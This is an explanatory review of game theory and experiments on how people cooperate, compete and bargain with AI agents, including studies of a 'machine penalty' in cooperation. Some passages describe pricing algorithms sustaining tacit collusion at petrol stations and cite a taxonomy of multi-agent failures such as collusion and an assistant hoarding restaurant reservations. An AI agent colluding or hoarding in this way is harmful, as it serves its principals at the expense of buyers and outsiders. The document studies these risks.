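# People and AI Agents in Strategic Settings: Collaboration, Competition, Collusion and the Foundations of Trust

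## What is a strategic setting with both people and AI agents in it?

A strategic setting is a situation in which two or more parties each make a choice, and each party's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Examples include drivers meeting at a narrow bridge and bidders at an auction. Game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies such settings, was developed to study people and the firms and states they run. Some of the parties are now AI agents, meaning software systems that choose their own moves. An AI agent may be a fixed rule written by a programmer, a learning algorithm that arrived at its rule by trial and error, or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that reads a description of the situation and replies with a move. These differences matter because a finding about a fixed rule may not hold for a language model.

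Petrol stations, whose prices can change several times a day, are one example. Harrington (2024) describes pricing software from a data company, a2i Systems, that many stations in Germany adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in pricing patterns. They found that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations that had a competitor. If the software were merely better at forecasting demand, one would expect stations without a competitor to gain as well.

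Suppose one station owner still sets her prices by hand, while the station across the road uses such a program. If she cuts her price by a cent, the program may match her within the hour. If she raises it, the program may follow, or it may hold its price and take her customers. Her best price depends on how the program will respond, and her rival's earnings depend on what she charges. Motorists choose only where to fill up, and they pay the prices that result.

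### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. In experiments the payoff is usually money. A strategy is a full plan for playing, including how to respond to other players. If two sellers set prices for a single day, a strategy can be just a price, such as 1.70. If they set prices every day for a year, a strategy can include a rule, such as charging whatever the rival charged the day before.

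A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. Many games also have several equilibria, so knowing them all may not be enough to predict which one the players will reach.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the numbers below (the row player's payoffs), a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

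| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, gives the general form of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 5), R is the reward for joint cooperation (3), P is the punishment for joint defection (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Researchers often also require that 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

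A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. The public goods game is the version for groups. Four people hold 10 coins each and may put some into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only half a coin for each coin they put in. If all four give everything, each ends with 20, but if one person keeps their coins while the other three give everything, that person ends with 25.

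In the trust game, a sender with 10 coins decides how many to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver then decides how much to return. If the sender passes everything and the receiver splits the resulting 30 evenly, both end up with 15. A purely selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who foresees that keeps the 10.

The ultimatum game is a simple form of bargaining. One player proposes how to divide 10 coins, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single coin, so one who refuses a low offer must care about something else as well.

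In a stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Neither hunter is therefore tempted to exploit a partner who cooperates. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, so this is a coordination game, in which the difficulty is settling on the same choice. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join in.

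Finally, price competition is a simplified version of the petrol owner's game. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs each of them 2 per unit. Ten buyers will each pay up to 6 for one unit. They all go to the cheaper seller, or divide evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 6, they share a profit of 40. But a seller who charges 5.99 takes all ten buyers and earns 39.90 instead of 20. The other seller then has the same reason to go lower still, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches cost. This is the competitive price, at which neither seller makes a profit.

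### The arithmetic of cooperation, and of collusion

This changes in a repeated game, where the same players meet again and a player may cooperate now to avoid retaliation later. The strength of that threat depends on how much players value future payoffs. Economists express this with the discount factor δ, where one coin in the next round is worth δ coins now. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, derives δ for firms from the interest rate. In laboratory experiments, δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round, and players never know which round is the last.

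Take the prisoner's dilemma above, and let both players follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once, and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the condition into 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

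δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

In general, the threshold for δ is (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from one betrayal divided by the difference between the betrayal and punishment payoffs. With δ at 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. With δ at 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3, so the threat no longer deters defection. The threat is credible because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium. Once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

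The sellers can do the same sum. Each promises itself, without a word to the other, to charge 6 as long as the other does and to go down to cost for ever after a single undercut. Sticking to 6 earns 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, or 20/(1 − δ). Undercutting by a hair earns practically 40 once, then nothing. The high price holds if 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, which again gives δ ≥ 1/2. The same formula produces it, with T = 40, R = 20 and P = 0, and the size of the profit cancels out. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, accordingly treat the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a pricing game with only two prices, and collusion as a form of cooperation. (The match is slightly loose. A seller whom the other undercuts earns zero, which is also what a price war brings, whereas the prisoner's dilemma needs S to lie below P. But S does not enter the threshold.)

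Ivaldi and colleagues extend the calculation to n sellers. Each then has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four. At a δ of 0.6, two sellers could hold the monopoly price, while three would end up pricing at cost. Equivalently, two sellers can collude if the interest rate from one pricing period to the next is at most 100 per cent, and three if it is at most 50 per cent. Interest over a few hours is far below 50 per cent, so impatience is hardly the obstacle to collusion for petrol stations that reprice several times a day. There must be other obstacles, such as the difficulty of settling on a common price without talking, or new competitors who enter when they see the high margins.

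A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Whether to cooperate therefore depends on how likely the other player is to do the same. If the other player follows either grim trigger or permanent defection, then with the payoffs in the table and δ at exactly 1/2, starting with cooperation makes sense only for a player who is certain that the other follows grim trigger. At a δ of 0.6 a probability of one half is enough, and at 0.8 one in seven. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants and found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating makes sense even for a player who doubts that the other will cooperate. For one set of payoffs, their estimates put cooperation in the opening round at 49 per cent when the game is very unlikely to continue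 and 62 per cent when it is very likely to. With experience the gap widened, and by the fifteenth repeated game the rates were 20 and 81 per cent.

Both players were people. Whether the same holds when one of them is a machine has to be tested, because each player's choice depends on what that player believes about the other.

When the players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, they are better off and nobody else is worse off. When the two sellers cooperate, however, the ten buyers each pay 6 for something they could have had for 2, so the sellers' gain of 40 comes from the buyers. Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the group. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that tacit collusion, which the sellers sustain just by responding to each other, may involve no communication at all. In the simplest case they describe, firms "trust each other to maintain collusive prices" until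 one of them deviates. By this reasoning, an AI agent that has become good at sustaining cooperation is also equipped to sustain a cartel, and we can't tell which it is doing from the players' payoffs alone, because those leave out any losses to outsiders.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the places a person can occupy

Trust is a person's willingness to let their own result depend on what another player does. Trustworthiness is the quality in that other player that makes such trust well placed. The trust game measures trust by how many coins the person sends and trustworthiness by how many the other player returns. Either can easily exist without the other, since people may trust a machine that will let them down or withhold coins from one that would have returned half.

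A player's choice is also easily misread as a sign of trust or a lack of it. Someone who defects in a single prisoner's dilemma may be afraid of getting 0, or may be confident that the other player will cooperate and want the 5. In a stag hunt, the same confidence would have led them to cooperate. This distinction matters particularly for machines. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, even though they did not mistrust the AI partners. Better evidence that an AI agent is trustworthy would do little to change the behavior of people who never doubted it.

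Trustworthiness also depends on who is relying on the agent. Two pricing programs that never undercut each other are trustworthy to the sellers, but buyers would be better off if the programs competed on price. Anyone who claims that an AI agent deserves trust therefore has to specify who is relying on it and for what. They also have to explain why the agent would behave that way in future, whether because of its incentives, its design or some device that commits it in advance.

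A person can have several roles in such a game. She may be the agent's partner, when both gain from matching or helping each other, or its rival, like the petrol station owner who sets her prices by hand. She may be the principal, a term Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. The owner across the road is a principal because he has delegated his pricing to the program and lives with the result. She may also be an outsider who makes no strategic move but bears the cost, like the motorist. These roles can overlap or change. If the owner who prices by hand finds that the program always matches her price increases, she becomes its partner instead of its rival, at the motorists' expense. Most laboratory games make people partners or rivals, so these studies can miss what happens to everyone else.

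### Where the research came from

Experimenters first used computer players to study people. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, participants played for money against a pre-programmed strategy, as Dal Bó and Fréchette recount. A program lets experimenters see how people respond to a given strategy, because it sticks to that strategy more reliably than a volunteer would. Many such studies accumulated before anyone read them as evidence about how people interact with machines, as March (2021) did in *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*. The working paper that preceded his article, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, covered 90 experiments and found that, broadly, people act more selfishly and more rationally when computer players are present, and can often exploit them.

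That literature often leaves out the machine's owner. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines, and the studies differ on who, if anyone, receives the money the machine wins. Some participants were told that a human would get it, some that nobody would, and others were told nothing. A machine whose winnings go to nobody is a poor stand-in for a program that sets prices for the station across the road.

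A second line of work began with the study of machines. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a programme called "machine behaviour", in which researchers would study AI systems by observing what they do in an environment, much as biologists study animals. Rahwan also complains in *Human-AI Cooperation* that progress in AI has long relied on competition with people, at chess or in quiz shows, while machines able to cooperate with people have received less attention. However, observing machines does not by itself show how people respond to them. For example, Kasberger and colleagues compare pairs of humans with pairs of learning algorithms in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, but no human in their experiment plays against an algorithm.

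Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, gave research on cooperation a name and an agenda. They define cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal rules. Their running example is a self-driving car in traffic. The car has to recognize that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it, and to interpret a police officer's wave. A driver might let the car cut across several lanes if it could commit to moving on rather than stopping in front of her. As an example of an institution, they ask whether a navigation app could direct drivers to routes that leave everyone better off. They also warn that success in this research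 could bring dangers, including exclusion, collusion and coercion.

Their four headings mostly concern what agents need to be able to do. Whether a human driver would make room for a car with all four abilities depends on the driver, and *The Future of Human-AI Interaction*, by researchers at LMU Munich, starts there. It asks whether you, stuck in traffic, would treat a car trying to join from a side road any differently if it had no driver. It describes people as turning from users of machines into "co-players".

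By 2025 the emphasis had moved towards what can go wrong. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of systems with several AI agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, to yield to emergency vehicles on the right, as in the United States, and another to yield on the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models without this training. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but who could all have done better, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A small-scale example they give is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Collusion is cooperation between agents that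 should not cooperate, and they cite the German petrol stations as an example.

They add seven conditions that make such failures likelier:

- private information
- the structure of the network that connects the agents
- selection pressures in training and use
- feedback between systems that adapt to each other
- difficulties of commitment and trust
- goals or abilities that emerge only in the group
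- security weaknesses

They suggest that miscoordination should mostly shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because these failures come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Findings about all three may therefore become outdated as AI systems improve.

The taxonomy is primarily about AI agents. Hammond and colleagues say they write mainly from a technical perspective and leave the benefits of such systems almost entirely aside. People appear chiefly as principals or victims of harm, and much less as players whose habits, suspicions and sense of fairness help determine a game's outcome. Behavioural science has the opposite gap. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that both theory and experiments in their field have mostly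 dealt with people interacting with other people.

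## How do researchers test a person and a machine in the same game?

Suppose people cooperate with each other in half of their prisoner's dilemmas, but with a computer program in only a third. They may care less about a machine than about a person. They may have been responding to the program's moves, if it played differently from a person. Or they may have assumed that nobody would receive the program's winnings, so defecting would hurt no one. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, which is difficult.

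### The partner's label and the partner's moves

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, recruited 1,847 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person played ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas. One group played against other people, another against an "imitator", a program that copies human play, and a third against an "optimizer", a learning algorithm trained to earn as much as possible for itself. Everyone knew in advance which kind of partner they had.

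At the start of each repeated game, the imitator picks one person from the human group at random and then plays as that person did. If she met the same history of moves four times and cooperated three times, the program cooperates with a probability of 75 per cent. If she never met that history, the program uses only the previous round, and if she never met that either, it uses the choices of the whole group. The optimizer learned by trial and error against the imitator. It bases its moves only on the first round and the latest one. Each has four possible outcomes, so it needs 17 rules, one for the opening move and one for each of the 16 combinations.

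Two cooperators got 90 points each and two defectors 40. A lone defector got 120 and a lone cooperator nothing. By the formula given earlier, cooperation can be an equilibrium once the probability of another round, δ, reaches (120 − 90)/(120 − 40) = 0.375. Blonski and colleagues test a stricter threshold that also counts what a player loses by cooperating alone:

δ* = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = (30 + 40)/120 ≈ 0.58.

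At this point it pays to open with cooperation even for a player who thinks the other is as likely to defect for ever as to follow grim trigger. The experiment used two values of δ below the threshold and one above it. These are the shares of people who cooperated in the opening round, leaving out each person's first three games as practice:

| Partner | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
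| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Optimizer | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The imitator cooperates about as often as people do, so its moves can hardly explain why people cooperated less with it. The optimizer, by contrast, always opened with defection at the two lower values of δ and always with cooperation at 0.85. This is what the stricter threshold predicts, although nothing in the optimizer's training referred to that theory. Yet even at 0.85, people cooperated less with the optimizer than with each other.

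At 0.85, people averaged 87 points a round against the optimizer, which averaged 56. The optimizer's lower score is odd because it was built to maximise its own payoff. This may be because it trained against a copy of people who believed they were playing with other people, then played people who knew they were playing with a machine.

The difference between the imitator and the optimizer is harder to interpret, because the two differed in both how they were described and how they played. Participants knew that the optimizer played to maximise its own payoff, and that alone may have made some of them less willing to cooperate. However, more than half of participants cooperated at the start of their first game whichever partner they had, and cooperation in the optimizer group at low δ fell sharply right afterwards. This suggests that much of the difference came from experience of how the optimizer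 played.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, varied the opponent and its description separately. Their 1,395 participants bid in a live auction for 100 points, in which both bidders paid their final bid but only the higher bidder won. The opponent was a person, an AI agent trained to imitate people, or one trained to do well against them. Some participants knew which type they faced, some knew only that it was one of two types with equal probability, and some read only that they had "an opponent". Participants with the same opponent could therefore have read different descriptions, and vice versa.

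With the opponent held fixed, mentioning a human raised the median price by 6.7 points, and mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. Facing either AI agent lowered the price by 9.3 points, whatever people had read. A study that changed the description and the opponent together could not have separated these effects. The separation depends on a statistical model that treats "your opponent may be human" like "your opponent is human" and adds the effect of the description to that of the opponent. If a description matters more when the opponent's play matches it, the estimates don't fully separate the two effects.

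### Who gets the machine's money

In the study by Blonski and colleagues, the human and imitator groups also differed in what happened to the partner's earnings. A human partner kept her earnings, while the imitator's stayed in the experimenters' budget and were not mentioned in the instructions. Some of the drop in cooperation may therefore have had little to do with the partner being a machine, since people may see less reason to be kind when no one benefits.

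von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested how much this matters. They read the instructions of 160 studies and found five ways of handling the machine's earnings. They then ran all five, alongside a group with human partners, in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States.

| Who gets the partner's earnings | Earlier studies | Sharing rate |
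|---|---|---|
| Human partner | – | 29.9% |
| Another participant, who takes no part in the game | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| Instructions say nothing | 132 | 14.5% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |

The sharing rate combines results from two games. In the dictator game, the participant chooses between two divisions of money, one better for herself and one better for the other player, who has no say. In the reciprocity game, the other player moves first and either settles on a fixed division or lets the participant choose. Letting her choose is kind if the fixed division would have given the other player more, and unkind if it would have given the participant more. The machine's moves in this game came from an algorithm trained to predict how human first movers had decided.

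Participants treated a human partner differently from a machine whose earnings the instructions did not mention. Telling them that a person would receive the machine's earnings closed roughly three fifths of that gap. The remaining gap is statistically significant, so having a machine between the participant and the recipient seems to make some difference. Participants treated the programmer, who had done some work, no better than an uninvolved stranger.

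Von Schenk and colleagues also used participants' choices to estimate how much weight they put on their partner's payoff. Participants who were ahead of a human partner would give up about 53 pence to raise that partner's payoff by £1. They would give up about 31 pence for a machine whose earnings went to a human, and close to nothing for a machine whose earnings did not. Participants who were behind would give up almost nothing for either a human or a machine. Similarly, people reciprocated a machine's kind move only if a human received its earnings.

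The study classed 55 per cent of participants as "spiteful" when their partner was a machine whose earnings went to nobody, compared with 11 per cent when the partner was human. "Spiteful" may be too strong a word in the machine's case, because reducing a payoff that no one will collect does little harm.

After the game, von Schenk and colleagues asked the participants who had not been told where the machine's money went where they thought it went. About 42 per cent thought that nobody got it, and 4 per cent thought the experimenter kept it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people, who answered the question without playing the game. In this group, 18 per cent thought that nobody got the money and 21 per cent thought the experimenter did. The players' answers thus made it easier to justify keeping the larger share. Because they answered after playing, it is unclear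 whether the belief led to selfish choices or was adopted afterwards to excuse them.

This affects how to read the older literature, because many researchers wanted a partner that people would not feel generous towards. In March's review of 90 experiments, 31 used computer players mainly to reduce noise, for example by replacing the buyers in a market so that only the sellers' behaviour varied. In others, computers played a particular kind of strategy or removed people's uncertainty about what others would do. Another group of studies, which began with Houser and Kurzban in 2002, used computers to exclude social motives. People in these studies typically played a public goods game with computers whose contributions the experimenter had fixed in advance, and they gave about half as much as people in all-human groups. The experimenters concluded that people who still gave to computers did so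 because they were confused about the game.

March's broad finding that people act more selfishly with computers rests partly on experiments designed to make them do so. As an exception, he cites Yamakawa and Okano, who found that contributions rose when some participants received the computer's earnings. Games in which nobody receives the machine's earnings therefore probably overstate how selfishly people would treat a company's program.

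### True and false descriptions

Researchers can change only how a partner is described by lying to participants about who or what they are playing. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with AI agents that were introduced as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The partner can then stay the same while the label changes, which is the cleanest comparison available.

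Economists nevertheless forbid deceiving participants. According to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), people who have been deceived stop trusting experimenters and may behave differently in later studies, which makes the participant pool less reliable for other researchers. Deception can also undermine the experiment, because a participant who suspects that the "human" is a program is no longer in the condition the researcher intended. March excludes studies that use deception from his review.

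Truthful designs instead leave participants unsure whether they are playing with machines. Farjam and Kirchkamp, whose experiment March describes, told traders in an artificial asset market that algorithms might be trading too. This was true because one group did trade with algorithms while another did not, and nobody knew which group they were in. Price bubbles in the group without algorithms were smaller than among traders who knew that everyone was human, so expecting that algorithms might be trading was enough to reduce the bubbles.

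The even chances in Ferraz and Houf's auction work the same way and have the same drawback, because a person who is told that her opponent may be a machine forms her own opinion about whether it is. Most participants in the auction guessed that they had faced an AI, including many who had not. The experiment therefore shows the effect of what participants were told, which may differ from the effect of what they believed.

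Researchers who tell people that they face a machine must also decide how much to tell them about its strategy. In most of the experiments March reviews, researchers explained the computer's strategy in full. This removes guesswork, but in a real market the owner of a petrol station can't see the pricing rule of the station across the road. March adds that participants may assume the computer's strategy is the correct way to play and copy it. Their behaviour would then change because of the explanation, regardless of what they think of machines.

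### How long they play, and compared with whom

Results from a single round can mislead researchers about repeated play. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, pairs with an AI agent reached a median price of about 75 points in the first round, compared with 47 for pairs of people. By the third or fourth round, the pairs of people had the higher median price, and this lasted until the thirtieth. Had the experiment stopped after one round, researchers would have concluded that AI opponents drive bidding up. Blonski and colleagues also found that the differences between their groups grew over the ten games. At low δ, cooperation with the optimizer had almost disappeared by the last game.

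Single encounters are still useful for studying generosity, because people have no strategic reason to be generous to a partner who can't reward or punish them later. For this reason, participants in von Schenk and colleagues' study made 30 separate choices without feedback, and one choice, drawn at random, determined their pay. The results show people's attitudes towards a machine's payoff, but they are little evidence of whether those attitudes would last through a month of working with it.

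Any claim that people treat machines differently also needs a group that plays with people. Only 54 of the 90 studies in March's review had one. Blonski and colleagues give a good reason not to take the human figures from an older paper instead. At low δ, their participants cooperated with each other more than those in several earlier experiments, including one of Blonski's own. They suspect this is because university laboratories recruit mostly students and Prolific doesn't. If they had compared their imitator group with the old figures for students, some or all of the effect might have disappeared.

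Another option is to let the same people face both kinds of opponent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants competed both with other participants and with language models. In the basic version, three players each name a number, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Comparing the same person's choices against each kind of opponent removes differences between samples. But it may make the purpose of the study obvious, and participants who see that the experimenter expects a difference may produce one. Blonski and colleagues, like von Schenk and colleagues, gave each person only one kind of partner.

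### Money at risk and answers on a form

Researchers measure trust either by what people do with money or by what they say. Questionnaires are cheap and can cover situations researchers couldn't stage, such as a self-driving car that must hit somebody. But people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and von Schenk and colleagues cite evidence that what people say they would do doesn't always match what they do when money depends on it.

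Choices about money in the trust game are as easy to misread as choices in the prisoner's dilemma. A sender may pass on her coins because she expects some back, because she likes a gamble or because she wants the receiver to have them. If the receiver is a machine whose earnings nobody collects, the last motive disappears, and she will send less even if she trusts the machine as much as she would a person.

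For this reason, the more informative studies measure choices and expectations separately. This let Deroy and colleagues distinguish lower cooperation with AI partners from mistrust of them. Blonski and colleagues paid participants for accurate answers about their partner's type and strategy, which gave participants a reason to report what they really thought. But they asked only after the last game, so the answers reflect what participants had learned by then as well as what they had expected beforehand.

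### How far the results carry

The stakes in these experiments are small and the encounters short. In the study by Blonski and colleagues, a round of mutual cooperation earned each player 9 pence, and participants took home £4.70 on average, more than half of it a fee for showing up. With δ at 0.85, a repeated game lasts about seven rounds on average. A business that deals with the same rival's software for years has more to lose and more time to learn, and it may employ people who are paid to think about these decisions. These differences don't make the laboratory results wrong, but the effects shouldn't be assumed to be the same size in markets or workplaces.

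The machines in these experiments also differ from those in use. In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) distinguish studies in which the AI is only a label, studies that build an AI for the purpose, and studies that use a real system, either in the laboratory or where it normally operates. Studying a real system where it normally operates is the most realistic option, but it gives researchers the least control, and repeating such a study may require access to a company's platform. An AI built for an experiment allows tight control, but Alekseev and Strobel consider it unlikely to be as sophisticated as a commercial system. Unlike a language model of late 2026, the optimizer, with its 17 situations, can't discuss the game or change its approach halfway through.

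Findings about how machines play therefore go out of date quickly, and they don't transfer well even between machines of the same period. The optimizer always opened with cooperation when the game was likely to continue, but another kind of reinforcement learner, which Kasberger and colleagues trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tended to cooperate less than people. Ferraz and Houf say that the effect of facing their agents is specific to those agents. Both agents had learned from 206 pairs of people. In only 28 of those pairs did both people finish with a profit, so the agents had few examples of a truce to learn from.

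Findings about how people react to a description may hold for longer, since they don't depend on what the machine can do. People in the auction responded to the words "trained to play optimally" whichever opponent they had. But the associations of such words can change. Blonski and colleagues collected their data between September 2023 and January 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for about a year, and they expect attitudes towards technology to vary over time and across cultures. They think their finding that algorithms make people's cooperation easier to predict is more likely to last.

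Experience with machines can also carry over to other settings. In a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues that March reviews, people first bargained with computers that followed the game-theoretic solution. When they bargained with other people afterwards, they kept playing closer to that solution. Someone who deals with AI agents every day at work may come to an experiment with habits that a participant in 2023 didn't have. Researchers could test this by repeating an old experiment with new participants. Simple programs are better for this than commercial systems because a researcher can keep the imitator exactly as it was, so any change in the results must come from the people.

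## Do people cooperate less with a machine than with a person?

In most experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human. Researchers call this gap the machine penalty. One experiment found a gap of 41 percentage points, while others found no gap.

People might cooperate less with machines for several reasons. They may not trust the machine to cooperate, so they hold back themselves. They may expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that, because they don't feel guilty about exploiting a machine. Or they may assume that it won't retaliate. A record of good behaviour could overcome distrust but might also invite exploitation.

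The explanations predict gaps in different games. Someone who distrusts machines would avoid relying on them even in a stag hunt, where she has no reason to betray a partner she expects to cooperate. Someone who feels no guilt about exploiting machines would treat them worse only where exploitation pays. Retaliation can matter only if the partner gets another move.

### Exploitation without distrust

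Deroy and colleagues built their 2021 experiments on these differences. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, to play a game once with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated with the same probability as people in its position had, and the instructions described it as developed to reason similarly to humans. Each point was worth two cents.

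In one version of the trust game, the sender could stop, which left both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the receiver. The receiver then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the sender. When the sender was a person, 75 per cent of receivers chose the even split, compared with 34 per cent when the sender was an AI agent. Distrust can't explain this gap, because the receivers already knew that the sender had cooperated. Senders, who did have to rely on the other player, trusted an AI agent about as often as they trusted a person (78 and 74 per cent).

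In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent of participants cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with an AI agent. Of those paired with a person, 59 per cent expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 52 per cent of those paired with the AI agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a person but only 54 per cent with the AI agent. The published counts imply that, among those who expected defection, 7 of 41 cooperated with a person and 8 of 49 with the AI agent, nearly the same share. Taken at face value, the lower expectations of the AI agent account for about 4 of the 13 points in the overall gap. The other 9 arise because participants who expected cooperation were more likely to defect against the AI agent than against a person.

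The game of Chicken is a sharper test of distrust, because distrust should make people cooperate more in it. Two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both give way, each gets 70 points. If only one gives way, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing. A driver who expects the other to push on should therefore give way. If people distrusted the AI agent, they should have given way to it more often than to a person, but they did so less often (56 per cent, compared with 69).

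In the stag hunt, two players who both hunted stag got 100 points each, while a player who hunted hare got 50 whatever the other did. When paired with a person, 86 per cent of participants hunted stag, compared with 80 per cent when paired with the AI agent. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The result also counts against the idea that people treat machines as opponents to beat. Anyone who mainly wanted to outscore the machine could have hunted hare while it hunted stag, earning 50 points instead of 100.

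The evidence is uneven, however. Deroy and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a gap only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken would both just miss the usual threshold for significance. The gap among receivers in the trust game would easily remain significant, and it appeared again when the researchers described the AI agent in other ways to 422 new participants. In Chicken, the same changes weakened the effect.

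### Distrust as well

A larger experiment points partly in the other direction. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT might decide for one player, who still received the money. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents them from choosing the tests that happen to work. In most treatments, participants made each choice twice, once in case the other player decided and once in case ChatGPT did. They received no feedback between games.

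The table compares the main results with those from 2021. Each cell gives the figure for a human decision first, then the figure for a machine's decision.

| Choice | Deroy and colleagues | Dvorak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sender trusts | 74% / 78% | 74% / 62% |
| Receiver repays trust | 75% / 34% | 2.55 / 2.35 coins out of 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% / 36% | 56% / 49% |
| Chicken | 69% / 56% | – |
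| Stag hunt | 86% / 80% | 76% / 70% |
| Picking the most popular of five planets | – | 69% / 60% |

In the planet game, two players each pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. Nobody gains from a mismatch, so guilt doesn't affect their choices. People were presumably less sure what ChatGPT would pick, and so less likely to pick the obvious planet themselves. The lower trust among senders is also hard to explain by exploitation.

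Both experiments found the same six-point gap in the stag hunt. In both, hunting stag was the better choice for anyone who thought their partner was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In the earlier experiment, Deroy and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, too few to detect a difference of that size reliably. Dvorak and colleagues compared two answers from each of nearly 2,000 people and found the difference clearly significant. Deroy and colleagues may therefore have missed a little distrust. They did find that people who expected an AI agent to hunt stag were less confident in that expectation than people who expected a person to do so.

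Dvorak and colleagues suggest that a general lack of trust is the most natural explanation, although they say they can't pinpoint the mechanism. Some of their results don't fit this explanation. Receivers decided how much to return assuming the sender had trusted them, yet they still returned less when ChatGPT had made the sender's choice. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, by 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Their concern for equality fell by more, 0.28 points, when AI decided for the other person. Lower trust and weaker concern for equality probably both played a part. Lower offers in the ultimatum game could reflect less concern for fairness or a guess that ChatGPT would accept less, and it did accept lower offers than people did.

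Some of the distrust was also justified. An early free version of ChatGPT returned little as a receiver in the trust game and seldom picked the popular planet. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so people who held back in those games for fear of defection were wrong. A later model might do better in the trust game and at picking the popular planet, which would make the participants' caution misplaced there too.

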